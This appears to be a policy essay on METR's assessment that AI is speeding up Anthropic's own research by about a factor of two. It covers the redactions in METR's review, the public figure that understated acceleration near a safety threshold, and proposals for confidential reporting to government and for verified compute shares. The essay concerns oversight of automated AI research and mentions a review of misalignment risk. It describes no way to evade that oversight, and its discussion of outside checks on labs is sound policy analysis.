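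According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. Outsiders who followed only public releases would have seen the acceleration later and probably underestimated it.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that a shortage of training compute, compute for experiments, data or better algorithms would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it is not confident in this conclusion.

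Experiment compute strongly affects how one interprets the result. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a model like the one Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, but with equal exponents of 0.5 for labour and experiment compute.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If compute for experiments provides no extra boost, AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine. She raises that requirement to about ten because the easiest ideas run out first. But if experiment compute had also provided a fourfold boost, a threefold speed-up in algorithms would need only 2.25 times the labour. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve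 times as productive. A published figure for experiment compute would narrow the range much more than another poll would.

### What readers could not see

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the report's most informative evidence before publication. METR could still disclose whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. METR put a statement about this at the top of the public version, described important redactions where they occurred, and included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

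Readers can therefore tell roughly how much of each conclusion they have to take on trust. The following draws on accounts by Cotra and by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger also known as thezvi:

| METR's conclusion | Public support | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | Benchmark index | Much of the other evidence |
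| AI now causes most of the acceleration | Summary of interviews and polls | METR's main reasons |
| No major bottleneck is likely within a year | METR's statement and its doubts | Analysis of the bottlenecks |

The benchmark result has the best public support. There is much less public evidence about what caused the acceleration, which matters more for predicting what happens next. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Even people at METR and Anthropic who had seen the hidden evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

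Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. That is a good reason to hide a training method but a weaker reason to hide broad compute shares, since a rival can't copy an experiment from the total computing used for all experiments. Publishing the shares might still encourage a rival to move compute from customers to research.

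Sceptics have cited the redactions to dispute METR's conclusions. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions two sceptics, one at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. Between them, they objected that the public report lacked rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from spending on compute, which was growing even faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the public doesn't have enough information to judge the rest of the spending. Publishing verified shares of computing, together with totals, would give both sides evidence to use.

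Anthropic removed nothing from another METR assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was published in October under stricter terms that let Anthropic veto the whole document. That review was relatively light and used only Anthropic's internal report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. The sensitivity of the data seems to have affected redaction more than the company's formal rights did.

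### A threshold at two

METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

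Both "below two" and "about two" are fair descriptions of 1.97, but they leave readers with very different impressions. Two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. The company could have avoided the problem by publishing a range, such as 1.5 to 2.5. If a statistic triggers a duty at some threshold, reporting only whether it is above or below that threshold hides the most when the figure is close.

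METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. Anthropic's policy counts only acceleration plausibly due to AI automating research, not to extra compute or other inputs. Checking whether Anthropic has met this condition therefore requires knowing how its research compute has grown.

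### Reporting to government, and the companies' position

Congress could settle some of this without publishing anything. Mowshowitz suggests that it obtain the full METR report, by subpoena if necessary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had asked the Senate for binding standards, would make such access routine. Its August 2026 framework, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have developers send the federal government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research. The reports would centre on measures an auditor can check and would cover how well people oversee the work. Developers would have to report any material change within four business days.

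In late October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) drew new attention to the group's plan in Defense One. The plan differs from Lifland's mainly in audience and scope. Officials would learn about automation in more depth than compute shares allow, but the public would learn nothing unless officials published a summary. ARI argues that without such reports, only the companies can tell whether safety standards still keep up with their best models. Without them, the public can't tell any more than the government can, which is a reason to publish any averages that pass the disclosure tests in the previous section.

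The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* goes further. Its first recommendation is that companies and industry bodies publish information about automated research.

None of the leading companies appears to have replied directly to the proposal for verified compute shares. Reuters, in the report carried by CNA, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its research speed.

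Amodei's 30 November outline for legislation is the closest thing to a company position. According to Common Dreams's summary, he supports risk assessments before training, evaluators with employee-like access, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The summary doesn't mention publishing compute shares. But by Lifland's argument, evaluators couldn't enforce the waiting period without a verified record of what the company's chips were doing, so Amodei's plan would need most of the same logs.
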